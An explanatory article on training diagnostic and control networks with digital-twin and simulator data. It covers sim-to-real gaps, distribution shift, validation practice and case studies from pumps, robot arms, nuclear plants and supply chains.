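# Training neural networks on digital-twin and simulator data: sim-to-real mismatch and validation across operating conditions

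## Digital twins, simulators and the data they produce

A simulator is a computer program that imitates how a physical system behaves over time. A digital twin is a simulation of one particular system, such as a single pump in a plant, that engineers update with data from that system and use to make decisions about it. Both can produce large amounts of artificial sensor data, which engineers use to train neural networks. These are programs that learn from examples to turn an input, such as a stretch of vibration signal, into an output, such as a diagnosis. The trained network must then work on the real machine, which never behaves exactly as the simulation does and will often run in conditions where nobody has compared the two.

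### What counts as a digital twin

Liu and David (2026), in *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data*, describe a simulator as a program that encodes a system's probabilistic behaviour and runs it. The record of a run is called a simulation trace, and these traces are the training data.

The term "digital twin" emerged around 2010 at NASA. *Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins* (2024), a study by the US National Academies, gives a widely used definition: a digital twin mimics the structure, context and behaviour of a system, takes in data from it continually, makes predictions and informs decisions. Information has to flow both ways. Measurements from the machine update the model, and the model's output leads to a change in the machine, such as a new control setting, maintenance date or sensor position. A person may carry out the change, and the loop may be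 slow, so updating an aircraft engine's twin after each flight is enough.

*Towards a Unifying Reference Model for Digital Twins of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) describes a stricter classification based only on automated data flows. A digital model has none, a digital shadow receives data automatically from the machine, and a digital twin also sends data back automatically. A system whose advice a technician follows by hand is therefore a digital shadow under this classification, although it meets the National Academies' definition of a digital twin.

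Many systems called digital twins don't meet the definition of one. Kritzinger and colleagues reviewed the manufacturing literature and found that many had no automated two-way exchange of data with the physical system, as recounted in *An Expert Survey on Models and Digital Twins* (2025). In medicine, *A scoping review of human digital twins in healthcare applications* (Tudor, Shargo and colleagues, 2025) found that 18 of 149 studies met the National Academies' definition, and only one of those 18 had a twin that changed the physical system automatically. The largest group, 56 studies, had built patient models that were neither updated nor used for decisions.

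*AI Simulation by Digital Twins* (2025), an earlier survey by Liu and David, gives some evidence to the contrary, classing 19 of 22 systems for training AI as real twins. But over three-quarters of that sample came from robotics and communication networks, where the equipment tends to have a data link already. In fault diagnosis, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) complain in *Digital Twin-Driven Adaptive Sim-to-Real Alignment via Reinforcement Learning* that most methods treat the twin as a "static data generator". The motor twin of Xia, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Bi-Directional Digital Twin Prototype Anchoring*, fits that description. They built a physics model from the motor's dimensions and electrical ratings, ran it at three speeds and kept the output as training data.

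An offline simulator can work well for training a network of this kind, since the network usually learns from one large batch of data. But the simulator represents the machine as it was when the engineers built the model. It is therefore useful to know when any "twin" was last updated with measurements from its machine.

### Why engineers train on simulated data

A diagnostic network needs many examples of each fault, and a well-run machine seldom produces them. Engineers can introduce faults on purpose, but this is difficult, as Bruinsma, Geertsma and colleagues (2023) show in *Motor current and vibration monitoring dataset for various faults*. They used two centrifugal pumps at a steelworks in the Netherlands and introduced one fault at a time. Contractors milled millimetre-wide grooves into bearings and bent a motor shaft in a press. The team checked the alignment of motor and pump before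 every measurement. Assembly still damaged the inner ring of each pump bearing, although the plan called for outer-ring damage only. The motor with the bent shaft has no healthy recording because it was new when the contractors bent it. One pump ran at three speeds and the other at one. The team never fully closed the inlet valve because doing so could have wrecked the pump.

In a simulation, most of these problems reduce to changing an input. Xia and colleagues simulated a broken rotor bar by cutting its electrical conductivity to nearly zero, and a short circuit in the motor's windings by lowering the resistance of one winding by 5%. Because they chose each fault, they didn't have to label the data separately, and the labels were certain to be correct for the simulation. But adding more labels can't establish whether a 5% drop in resistance resembles real insulation failure.

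### An example: one pump, four health states

In a hypothetical factory, an electric motor drives a centrifugal pump that circulates water. An accelerometer on the motor's bearing housing measures vibration, and clamps around the motor's cables measure current. A neural network takes in one second of both signals at a time and outputs one of four health states: healthy, bearing fault, winding fault (a partial short circuit in the motor's coils) or cavitation (vapour bubbles that form in the pump and damage it as they collapse). The factory has two years of healthy recordings but recordings of only a handful of faults, so its engineers train the network on data from a digital twin.

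An operating condition is one combination of the variables that affect how equipment behaves. Six matter for this pump.

| Variable | Range in service | Effect on the readings |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 900 to 1,500 revolutions per minute | Moves every vibration frequency that depends on rotation |
| Load | 40 to 100% of rated flow | Raises or lowers the current |
| Fluid temperature | 5 to 70 °C | Warmer water cavitates more easily |
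| Supply voltage | 10% either side of nominal | Changes the current the motor draws for the same work |
| Wear | 0 to 20,000 hours since overhaul | Makes a healthy pump vibrate more |
| Sensor age | 0 to 6 years | Lets the sensor's sensitivity drift |

An operating condition is one specific combination of factors, such as a speed of 1,200 revolutions per minute at 80% flow, with water at 20 °C, nominal voltage, 3,000 hours of wear and a one-year-old sensor. The operating range is all the conditions in which the plant's operators intend to use the network.

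Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Multi-mode fault diagnosis datasets of three-phase asynchronous motor under variable working conditions* that vibration and current are good indicators of a motor's health, but that changing speeds and loads complicate the diagnosis. For example, in one of the motor bearings that Bruinsma and colleagues used, a defect on the outer ring causes 3.037 impacts per revolution. In the invented pump, the same bearing would produce a peak at 75.9 hertz at top speed and at 45.6 hertz at the lowest speed, 900 revolutions per minute. A network trained only on data from top speed may learn to associate a peak near 76 hertz with a bearing fault, and it would then miss the same defect at the lowest speed.

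### Verification, calibration, validation and uncertainty

Engineers check a twin in several ways whose names are easy to confuse. One is verification, which tests whether the program solves its equations correctly. For example, engineers might halve the simulation's time step and find that the peak current moves from 21.30 to 21.31 amperes, which is close enough here. Verification requires no data from the real pump.

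Calibration means adjusting the twin's parameters so that its output matches real measurements. The damping inside a bearing, for example, is hard to measure directly, so engineers infer it from the vibration, which is a type of inverse problem. Some mismatch, called model error, may remain whatever parameter values they choose, because the equations leave something out, such as a resonance in the pipework.

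Validation determines how well the twin represents the real system "from the perspective of the intended uses of the model", as the National Academies put it. It needs real measurements from tests or operating records, preferably measurements that were not used in the calibration. Uncertainty quantification gives each prediction a range, such as vibration between 2.6 and 3.4 millimetres per second instead of 3.0, and works out how much of that range comes from the sensors, the parameters and the equations.

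Machine-learning engineers use "validation" in another sense. Their validation set is data they hold back from training and use to compare versions of the network. Suppose the pump's engineers simulate 40,000 one-second windows and hold back 8,000, on which their network scores 98%. Those 8,000 came from the same twin as the training windows, so the score is no evidence that the twin resembles the pump. Simulation specialists also disagree about the word. In their panel paper *The Present and Evolution of Twinning*, D'Ambrogio, Hua and colleagues (2025) remark that they use it in two senses among themselves.

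These checks also go out of date as parts wear, technicians replace sensors and programmers revise the model, so the National Academies want verification, validation and uncertainty quantification to continue for as long as the twin is in use. Practice still falls short of this. Tudor and colleagues found that only two of the 149 studies they reviewed mentioned all three together.

### Fit for purpose

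A twin is valid only for particular uses. The National Academies advise engineers to choose a level of detail that makes the twin fit for purpose, given the quantities they want to predict, the computing power they have and the cost they can accept. If the plant's engineers want to forecast the electricity bill, the twin must predict average current to within a few per cent, and its accuracy on the bearings hardly matters. If they want to train the diagnostic network, a 10% error in average current may do no harm, but the twin must reproduce the differences between the four health states accurately across the operating range. The National Academies acknowledge that deciding whether a twin meets such a standard is still partly an unsolved mathematical problem.

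A digital twin's purpose includes the conditions in which it will be used. D'Ambrogio and colleagues use "validity range" for the conditions under which a twin's models accurately represent the physical system. The tested part of that range can be narrow. In their motor study, Xia and colleagues compared simulated and measured currents at only one speed, 2,700 revolutions per minute, and one load, using 40 pairs of samples for each health state. The waveforms matched closely, with median correlations between 0.973 and 0.994, where 1 is a perfect match. They reasonably concluded that the simulated data could supply diagnostic knowledge but could not replace measurements.

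They then tested networks at three speeds. With one labelled real example per health state for adaptation, the configuration they call the baseline scored 77% at 2,700 revolutions per minute, 55% at 1,200 and 31% at 2,400. Guessing among the four states would score 25%. Their full method scored 75% at 1,200. The baseline may have scored lower at 1,200 and 2,400 because the twin was worse at those speeds, or because the faults are harder to tell apart there. A comparison at 2,700 alone can't show which explanation is right.

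### Two kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a network trained on and the data it receives in use. For a reading x and a health state y, P(x) is how often each reading occurs, and P(y | x) is the probability of each health state given that reading.

Covariate shift is a change in P(x) while P(y | x) stays the same. Suppose the network errs on 2% of windows at low speed and 12% at high speed, because the engineers simulated few high-speed runs. If high speeds make up 10% of the simulated data, the overall error on that data is 3%. The factory then raises production, and the pump spends 60% of its time at high speed. The error rises to 8%, although P(y | x) has not changed. More training examples from high speeds would help.

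In concept shift, P(y | x) changes, so the same reading comes to indicate a different health state. For example, a vibration of 4 millimetres per second might nearly always indicate a bearing fault in a freshly overhauled pump, but after 15,000 hours a healthy pump may vibrate that much. A network trained on a twin of the freshly overhauled pump will then raise false alarms, and more data from the same twin would reinforce the mistake. Engineers have to correct the twin, collect new labels, or give the network another input that distinguishes the two cases, such as hours since overhaul.

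Even a perfect twin can cause concept shift if the mix of health states is wrong. Simulated runs come already labeled, so engineers tend to generate as many faulty runs as healthy ones. For example, a training set might contain equal numbers of healthy runs and bearing faults, with a certain reading 20 times as likely with the fault as without it. That reading indicates a fault 95% of the time (20 out of 21) in the training set, but only 17% of the time on a real pump that has a bearing fault for 1% of its running time and is otherwise healthy. Engineers who know the real proportions can correct for this, but an uncorrected network will overdiagnose faults.

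An imperfect twin usually causes both kinds of shift at once. Wang and colleagues describe the problem as a difference in P(x | y), the distribution of readings x for a given health state y. The features their network extracted from real and simulated bearing faults of the same type barely overlapped along the main axis of variation, scoring at most 0.038 on a scale where 1 means identical.

### The reality gap and the performance gap

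Sim-to-real mismatch, the difference between how the twin behaves and how the real system behaves, also goes by the name of reality gap. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, split it into two main parts:

$$G_{\text{dyn}} = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim \text{real}}\big[D\big(T_{\text{sim}}(\cdot\mid s,a)\,\|\,T_{\text{real}}(\cdot\mid s,a)\big)\big]$$

$$G_{\text{perc}} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim \text{real}}\big[D\big(O_{\text{sim}}(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,O_{\text{real}}(\cdot\mid s)\big)\big]$$

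Here s is the state of the system (for the pump, variables such as speed, temperature and bearing condition) and a is a command, such as a new speed setting. T gives the probabilities of the next state, O gives the probabilities of the sensor readings, and D is any measure of how much two distributions differ. E is an average over the states the real system visits. The dynamics gap, G_dyn, is the average error in how the simulated pump's state changes, and the perception gap, G_perc, is the average error in the simulated sensor readings.

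The performance gap concerns the network:

$$G_{\text{perf}} = \lvert J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)\rvert$$

In robotics, π is a control policy and J is its expected total reward, with later rewards discounted. For the pump, π is the diagnostic network and J can be its accuracy. A network that scores 97% on simulated data and 81% on the real pump has a performance gap of 16 percentage points. Aljalbout and colleagues make a small performance gap the goal of transfer, but accuracy on the real pump has to be considered alongside the gap, because a network that scores 55% in both places has a gap of zero and is useless.

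A network trained on data from an inaccurate twin can still perform well. Suppose healthy pumps vibrate at 2 millimetres per second and pumps with a bearing fault at 6, and the twin makes both figures 20% too high, at 2.4 and 7.2. A network that learns to separate the two at the midpoint, 4.8, will still classify the real pumps correctly. Aljalbout and colleagues hold that exact replication is neither achievable nor necessary. They cite work on robot control in which models that were most accurate where good performance depended on it beat uniformly accurate models, and in which simulator settings tuned for control performance beat the most probable physical values. Those results concern controllers, but the same reasoning applies to diagnosis as long as the twin's errors leave the boundaries between health states roughly where they were.

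The opposite failure, a low average gap that hides a serious mismatch, is harder to notice. Both reality-gap formulas average over the states the real system visits, and a pump is healthy nearly all the time. Suppose a pump cavitates for 1% of its running time, and its twin has a discrepancy D of 0.02 when the pump is healthy and 1.0 when it cavitates. The average is about 0.03. A second twin with a discrepancy of 0.10 everywhere has an average about three times as large, but it may well train the better network because the first twin simulates cavitation so poorly. Overall accuracy can hide the same problem, since a network that misses every case of cavitation can still be right 99% of the time.

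Comparing whole waveforms has a similar weakness. If a motor current consists of a 10-ampere wave at the supply frequency and a 0.5-ampere component that reveals the fault, the output of a twin that omits the fault component still has a correlation of 0.999 with the real signal. Xia and colleagues rightly examined the fault frequencies separately, but the average gains they report at those frequencies come only from the simulated currents.

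## How networks trained on simulated data fail on real equipment

A network fails on a real machine when it relies on something the simulation gets wrong. The risk therefore depends on both the simulation's errors and what the network learned from them.

### Causes of mismatch

Every simulator simplifies the physics. Robot simulators usually treat the links of an arm as rigid and reduce contact between surfaces to a few points or springs. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a robot trained this way may let objects slip from its grip. In the hypothetical pump, suppose the twin leaves out a resonance in the pipework near 60 hertz. At 1,200 revolutions per minute, the third harmonic of the shaft's rotation is at 60.0 hertz, and a defect on the bearing's outer ring produces a peak at 60.7 hertz. The resonance amplifies the harmonic even in a healthy pump, and one second of signal is too short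 to separate frequencies less than about 1 hertz apart. The network may then report bearing faults in healthy pumps, but only near that speed.

A simulator can have the right equations but use the wrong parameter values. A robot trained in a simulation with inaccurate mass or friction will overshoot or undershoot its target. Suppose the pump's twin has too little damping in the bearing, so that a faulty pump vibrates at 6 millimetres per second in simulation and a healthy one at 2. The network learns to classify vibration above 4 as a fault. The real bearing has more damping, so the faulty pump vibrates at only 3.5 and the network misses the fault.

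Simulated sensor readings tend to be cleaner than real ones. Liu and David note that simulated data often lacks the noise, variability and rare events of real data. Engineers can add noise, but many simulators offer only independent random errors of a fixed size, whereas real sensor errors depend on temperature and motion and persist from one reading to the next. Averaging 100 readings cuts independent noise to a tenth but does not reduce an error that all 100 share. A network that learned in simulation to average out noise may therefore mistake slow sensor drift for a change in the equipment.

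Simulators also tend to model motors as responding to commands instantly and proportionally. Real motors lag and have dead zones, and the manufacturer's control software filters commands in ways that customers usually can't inspect. Aljalbout and colleagues list jerky, delayed or unstable motion as the result. The mismatch can also affect diagnostic networks. Suppose a real pump takes ten seconds to go from 900 to 1,500 revolutions per minute, but the simulated one changes speed instantly. A network trained on the simulation with the commanded speed as an input will associate the new command with a bearing peak at 75.9 hertz, while the real peak is still climbing from 45.6 hertz.

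Timing and logging errors are harder to spot because each reading looks plausible. Petersen, Jawahar and colleagues (2026), in *FactoryNet*, describe a large collection of recordings from real and simulated industrial machines, mostly robot arms, and disclose several such errors of their own. Their simulator logged each commanded joint position one control step ahead of the measured position, which is 8 milliseconds on most of the arms. For a joint turning at 0.96 radians per second, this offset alone looks like a position error of 0.44 degrees. The offset made the position errors of healthy simulated arms three to six times as large as those of the real robot. One simulated arm logged 125 readings a second, while its real counterpart logged between about 8 and 49, depending on the session. In a separate programming mistake, a correction meant to cancel the weight of the carried part had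 the wrong sign and added the weight instead.

A machine changes with wear and heat while its simulator stays the same. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026) gives the example of particle accelerators, which drift with temperature, radiation damage and mechanical settling until a controller trained in simulation performs worse or even behaves dangerously. In an electric motor, the resistance of the copper windings rises about 0.4% per °C, so warming by 13 °C adds about 5%. A partial short circuit lowers the resistance of one winding, whereas heat raises it in all of them. The two can be told apart in principle, but a twin with a constant temperature gives the network no examples of heating from which to learn the difference.

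### Features that exist only in the simulation

Training favours any pattern that predicts the label, including patterns that the simulator creates by accident. Suppose the pump's twin produces no vibration above 5 kilohertz when the pump is healthy, but the simulated impacts of a bearing fault cause small numerical errors in that band. The network can score almost perfectly in simulation by checking whether the band is empty. A real accelerometer always picks up some noise in that band, so on the real pump the network reports a bearing fault all the time.

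Petersen and colleagues found a feature of this kind in an early version of their data. A channel labelled as the simulated tool's tracking error (the difference between its commanded and actual position) actually held the distance from the tool to the point where it was due to pick up or put down a part. This distance largely indicates which stage of the task the arm is in. They left the channel out of their tests.

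Mixing real and simulated data can create another shortcut. Wang and colleagues trained their bearing network on real recordings of healthy bearings and a mixture of real and simulated recordings of faults. When 10% of the fault data was real, the network was 81.7% accurate on real test data and mistook many faults for healthy bearings. Only 65.3% of the samples it labelled healthy were actually healthy. With 70% real fault data, accuracy rose to 90.7%. Wang and colleagues attributed the errors to poorly defined fault boundaries when real examples are scarce. But in the 10% mix, all the healthy examples were real and most of the faulty ones were simulated, so the network may also have learned to treat anything that looked real as healthy.

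In *Fault Diagnosis using eXplainable AI*, Brito, Susto and colleagues (2022) made this shortcut less likely by adding artificial fault patterns to a machine's own recorded vibration and training a network on the result. Because the background comes from the same machine in every class, the network can't use it to infer the label. They tested the method on three real datasets covering different faults. The method applies only to steady operating conditions, since the frequencies of the fault patterns depend on the machine's speed.

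Features learned in simulation may also help on one machine and hurt on another. Wang and colleagues froze the part of their network that extracts features and trained only a simple classifier on top. On one public bearing dataset, features learned from simulated data gave 86.1% accuracy, against 89.1% for random, untrained features. On a slow, heavily loaded bearing they tested themselves, the simulated data raised accuracy from the 74.4% of random features to 78.0%. On their main dataset, pretraining on simulated data added 1.1 percentage points, which is too little to mean much because they ran the experiments with a single random seed.

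### Controllers that exploit simulator errors

Engineers often train controllers by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many actions and repeats those that earn the highest reward. If the simulator wrongly rewards an action, the controller will tend to learn it. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a controller can perform well in simulation by exploiting the simulator's inaccuracies, and that the same behaviour can endanger a real robot and the people near it.

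Small errors in the twin are enough to cause this effect. Suppose a program tries 1,000 speed schedules for the pump, each of which would really save 5% of its energy, and the twin's estimate of each saving has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The schedule that looks best in simulation will appear to save about 11.5%, but the real pump will still save only 5%. With a million schedules, the best would appear to save nearly 15%. A more thorough search widens the gap between simulated and real savings because it is more likely to include a schedule with a large overestimate.

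Measured failures can be severe. *CoRMA* (2026) reports tests of the FORGE method on two robot assembly tasks, meshing gears and inserting pegs. FORGE succeeded almost every time in simulation, but only 25.0% and 12.5% of the time on the real robot. These figures are rough because they come from tens of trials, but the drop is far too large to be chance. Inaccurate contact physics could cause the same failures in a controller that had not exploited simulator errors, so the drop does not prove that FORGE did. *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2026) describes a near-complete failure on a test platform for connected devices, where a controller trained in simulation had a normalized score below 0.03 on both systems that involved real-world factors.

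### FactoryNet: the same tasks on simulated and real arms

Petersen and colleagues tested what carries over from simulated robot arms to real ones. The FactoryNet dataset contains 56,591 recordings of a machine carrying out a task from start to finish. Of these, 14,847 are real, most of them from two laboratory arms, a small UR3 and a larger KUKA KR10. The team deliberately caused faults, for instance by clamping a plastic block in the arm's path or putting eight layers of towels under its base. The other 41,744 recordings come from simulations of five arms, including the UR3 and the KR10, picking up a part and placing it elsewhere. The team had fitted the motion of the simulated UR3 and KR10 to real recordings of healthy arms, but had not yet fitted the behaviour of the faults.

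The transfer tests mainly used MiniRocket, which passes a stretch of signal through a fixed set of filters and trains a simple linear classifier on the output. The first task was to recognize the stage of the cycle, such as lifting the part or releasing it, from the position and speed of the tool. A classifier trained only on simulated data reached 76% of the accuracy of one trained on real data on the UR3, and 67% on the KR10. If the classifier trained on real data were right 90% of the time on the UR3, for example, the one trained on simulated data would be right 68% of the time. With all the recording sessions pooled, the fractions were 68% on the UR3 and 66% on the KR10. Guessing among the seven stages in the test would be right 14% of the time.

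Classifiers trained on simulated data scored higher than those trained on real data from a different robot. Scores ranged from 0 to 1, with penalties for both missed stages and false ones. On the real UR3, a classifier trained on the real KR10 scored 0.227, while one trained on all five simulated arms scored 0.411. On the real KR10, a classifier trained on the real UR3 scored 0.145, while one trained on the simulated arms scored 0.407. The simulated arms cover a range of sizes and speeds, which may explain the advantage, but the team did not test this.

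The second task was to tell faulty runs from healthy ones. The team measured success by AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". A detector gives each recording a score s, which should be higher for faulty recordings. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen faulty recording scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{faulty}} > s_{\text{healthy}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_{\text{faulty}} = s_{\text{healthy}})$$

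Suppose two faulty recordings score 0.9 and 0.4, and three healthy ones score 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6. The faulty recording scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one faulty and one healthy recording, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Perfect separation gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. A score well below 0.5 means the detector usually scores healthy recordings higher than faulty ones.

AUROC does not depend on how common faults are, so a detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms. For example, a detector with an AUROC of about 0.96 could catch 90% of faults and raise a false alarm on 10% of healthy recordings. If 1% of recordings are faulty, only about 8% of its alarms will be real.

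Detectors trained on uncalibrated simulation did not perform detectably better than chance on the real arms. They scored between 0.44 and 0.58, and every 95% confidence interval included 0.5. Statistically aligning the simulated and real features did not help. Detectors trained on real joint errors and motor currents scored about 0.85 to 0.90 in tests within the same recording session. In one test, adding simulated data to 200 real recordings lowered the score from 0.686 to 0.583.

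Petersen and colleagues attribute the difference between the two tasks to the signals involved. The stages of a task appear in the arm's motion, which the simulator reproduces well, whereas faults appear mainly in the motors' effort, which it reproduces badly. A separate experiment on real faults in another arm supports the point about faults. They trained networks to predict various signals from the commanded motion and treated a large prediction error as a sign of a fault. Predicting torque sensor readings gave an AUROC of 0.948, while predicting joint positions and speeds gave 0.613.

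Real data also had limits. A detector trained in one UR3 session and tested in another scored 0.64 to 1.00 on fault types included in its training data, but mostly near 0.5 on new types. The team had also recorded many faults on different days or at different speeds from the healthy runs, so a detector could separate the two by day or speed instead of by the fault itself. On the KR10, the calendar day alone predicted whether a run was faulty with an AUROC of 0.937. The team therefore tested within single sessions, which left small test sets. Each half of the main KR10 session had only 21 healthy runs.

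### Calibrating the simulator for one fault

The team then calibrated the simulator for one fault on the UR3, a box that weighed 1.2 kilograms instead of 0.6. They set the two masses, the moment the arm takes up the load, the controller's compensation for the expected weight, and several small delays. A detector trained only on simulated data then reached an AUROC of 0.91–0.98 on real motor current, up from 0.61. A detector trained on real data scored 0.99–1.00.

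Detection from joint position errors was less successful. It reached only 0.59–0.67 after the physical calibration, and rose to 0.76–0.79 once the simulator also imitated the irregular timing of the real robot's logger. Training on real data gave 0.94. An engineer who had calibrated only the physics might have concluded that joint position errors were useless for detection.

Petersen and colleagues rightly call the result a case study. They used real recordings of the fault to calibrate the simulator, so the method can't yet replace recordings of a fault that nobody has observed. Some of those recordings were also in the test data. The gripper also paused for different lengths of time in healthy and faulty runs, and pause length alone separated the two perfectly. The researchers left the pauses out of the main comparison and found little connection between pause length and the detector's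 scores, but they couldn't rule out other differences between the recordings.

The calibration did not carry over to the KR10 either. On a different payload fault, the detector scored 0.52 from position errors and 0.42 from motor current. The extra weight shifted the current in opposite directions on the two robots. The KR10 data were a poor test of transfer, though, because the faulty runs were also slower than the healthy ones, and speed alone separated the two with an AUROC of 0.98.

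### Simulated faults that left no trace

Before testing anything, the team generated 37,500 simulated runs with faults and kept a run only if the fault left a measurable effect, such as unusually high torque or a dropped part. They rejected 6,072 runs, 5,138 of them because the fault had left no trace. The filter is sensible because a network learns nothing useful from a fault label on a run that looks healthy in every channel. But the team acknowledges that the remaining faults are easier to detect than the ones they set out to simulate.

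A hypothetical detector that caught 90% of the 31,428 faults that passed the filter and none of the 5,138 that left no trace would have a detection rate of 77% over both groups. The filter also changes the mix of faults. On the simulated UR3, all 1,250 runs in which the gripper dropped its load passed the filter, but only 439 of 1,250 runs with wrongly timed motor current did. A fault that leaves no trace in simulation may still leave one on a real machine, in a signal that the simulator does not model. Engineers who filter their data this way should report how many faults of each type they removed and not present the score on the rest as the detection rate for all faults.

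### Training and testing on the same simulator

As with the pump's validation set, testing a network on data from its training simulator can't reveal that simulator's errors. FactoryNet allows a direct comparison. All the detectors below used the tool's position and speed.

| Training data | Test data | AUROC for faults |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated UR3 | Simulated UR3 | 0.947 |
| Four other simulated arms | Simulated UR3 | 0.842 |
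| Simulated UR3 | Real UR3 | 0.459 |
| Real UR3 | Real UR3, same session | 0.65 |

The score of 0.842 did not predict how the detector would perform on the real UR3. The test seems demanding because it used an arm that was absent from the training data, but it used the same simulator. Even a detector trained on the real arm reached only 0.65, so the real faults barely affected the motion of the tool, while the simulated ones affected it strongly. The filter that removed faults that left no trace may have contributed to this difference. The simulated and real faults were also not necessarily of the same types, so part of the difference may come from the choice of faults.

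Research on nuclear reactors has long relied on simulators because researchers can't break a coolant pipe in a working plant to collect data. In *Research on an intelligent fault diagnosis method for nuclear power plants*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a network to distinguish normal operation from three kinds of accident: a loss of coolant, a broken steam line and a ruptured steam generator tube. It was right 98.8% of the time, but the training and test data came from the same simulator, and the reactor was at 100% power in every run.

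The simulated accidents differed only in the size of the break, which took 20 values. The training data included no reactor running normally at half power, where the normal steam flow is much lower. The 98.8% result therefore doesn't show whether the network would diagnose such a reactor correctly or report an accident. Normal operation also made up only 6% of the samples, whereas a real reactor runs normally almost all the time. To imitate real instruments, the team added random noise with a standard deviation of 5%, which does not cover sensors that drift or stick.

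Fang and colleagues also report using accuracy on the test data to choose five of the network's settings, including its learning rate. This is likely to make the final score somewhat too high, even for simulated data. The comparison with other networks is more useful. A standard convolutional network scored 92.5% on the same data, which is evidence that the new design suits this kind of signal.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Composite Fault Diagnosis Model for NPPs Based on Bayesian-EfficientNet Module*, simulated a different type of reactor at 50, 75 and 100% power. They turned 10,725 plant readings at each moment into a small greyscale image for the network to classify, and their best network scored 95.4%. Their simulations cover more of the operating range, but the test data came from the same three power levels as the training data, so the score does not measure performance at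 other levels, such as 60%. They simulated combinations of two faults only at full power. The two teams used different reactors, faults and networks, so the lower score does not measure the effect of adding power levels.

The way engineers split simulated data can inflate a score further. Fang and colleagues cut their signals into two-minute windows that start one second apart, so neighbouring windows share 119 of their 120 seconds. If engineers cut the windows before assigning them at random to the training and test sets, many test windows will be almost exact copies of training windows. Fang and colleagues split the data before cutting it, which avoids direct copies. Keeping each simulated run entirely in one set is safer still.

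More recent benchmarks make studies easier to compare but still rely on simulated data. According to *Chi-Squared Detection of Physical Accident Signatures in Nuclear Power Plant Data*, most earlier studies used private simulators, and researchers created an open dataset of 17 accident scenarios and normal operation in response. That dataset also comes from a simulator. Others have checked the simulator against the course of the Fukushima Daiichi accident, but this tests the simulator in one kind of accident, not a network's accuracy in a working plant. In electrical power, *EvEMTBench* (2026), a benchmark for networks that detect faults on the grid, states that its simulation results do not establish how the networks would perform on field measurements or whether they are ready for use.

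### Failures and successes in other fields

According to *Physical AI* (2026), simulated data is most useful when a task needs exact labels and broad coverage and the physics is easy to model. Real data is hard to replace when the outcome depends on contact, deformation or motor behaviour. The results from robot arms fit this rule. Recognizing the stages of a task carried over to real equipment fairly well, but inserting pegs and detecting faults did not.

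Signals missing from simulations cause a similar problem in medicine. Networks that analyse magnetic resonance spectroscopy, which measures the chemicals in a patient's tissue, often train on simulated data. *Synthetic Data in MR Spectroscopy*, a review, warns that performance falls when the simulations lack realistic nuisance signals or the variation between measurement methods. It recommends more realistic simulations and early checks for differences between simulated and real data.

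Some networks trained in simulation have also clearly succeeded on physical machines. Aljalbout and colleagues describe drone controllers that relied on training in simulation and beat human champions in races, and four-legged robots that learned in simulation to walk over difficult ground. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* cites two teams whose controllers worked on real particle accelerators with little or no further training.

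The most carefully measured success comes from supply chains. *Forecasting from Counterfactual Simulator Rollouts* (Wang, Perrault-Joncas and colleagues at Amazon, 2026) studied two occasions when a large retailer introduced a new program for ordering stock. The retailer needed to forecast how many goods would arrive at its warehouses, but had no data on how the new program would behave. The researchers trained one forecaster on simulations of the new program and an identical one on real records from earlier programs, then compared both with what actually happened.

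The forecaster trained on simulated data had the smaller average error at every reported forecasting distance. In the first study, which covered about 20,000 products for a year, its error for forecasts two weeks ahead was 11.7%, compared with 14.8% for the other forecaster. In the second, which covered about 100,000 products over three months, the errors were 15.3% and 27.8%. The confidence intervals for these figures overlap in both studies, though only slightly in the second. Correcting the forecasts with early results from the new program reduced the error further in some cases, by up to 2.5 percentage points.

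The simulator was far from perfect. In the first study, real deliveries of individual products were on average about two-thirds of the simulated ones. But much of the training data was real, because the simulator replayed real records of demand, prices and delivery times and calculated only the resulting orders, stock and deliveries. The competing forecaster was also at a serious disadvantage because its records, though accurate, described programs that the company no longer used.

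Engineers responsible for the hypothetical pump could face the same choice. If the factory raises production and the pump moves from low to high speed, two years of real low-speed recordings may be less useful than simulated high-speed data. That depends on how well the twin represents the pump at high speed, where the engineers have few measurements to check it against.

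## Choosing which operating conditions to test, and why not all can be tested

The pump's engineers need to know which other conditions, such as hot water or a worn bearing, will occur at high speed when the network is in use before they can judge how far to trust the twin there. They can then mark the conditions in which someone has compared the twin with the pump, and choose tests for the rest.

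### Writing down the operating range

Engineers of self-driving cars call the operating range an operational design domain (ODD), and the aviation industry now uses the term too. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure for turning an ODD into a list of conditions to test. Engineers first merge variables that describe much the same thing, such as the type and intensity of rain. They then work out how the remaining variables depend on one another, remove combinations that can't occur or don't matter, and divide what is left into bins that they can count.

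The pump has six variables with known limits, but some combinations within those limits are impossible. The flow through a centrifugal pump is roughly proportional to its speed. Suppose this pump can deliver at most 60% of its rated flow at 900 revolutions per minute, which is 60% of its top speed. The engineers can then safely exclude full flow at that speed. They have less reason to exclude a combination only because it is missing from two years of records, since hot water on a day of low voltage may be rare but possible. Stefani and colleagues also distinguish between dependencies that follow from physical laws and those estimated from data. They want the certification authority to agree before engineers exclude a combination as too improbable.

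*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) notes that the limits of single variables can be obvious while the relationships between them are almost impossible to define in advance, for example when they depend on the weather. According to *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), engineers mostly turn to machine learning because they can't fully specify the operating range. They should therefore expect to revise the written range after the network enters service.

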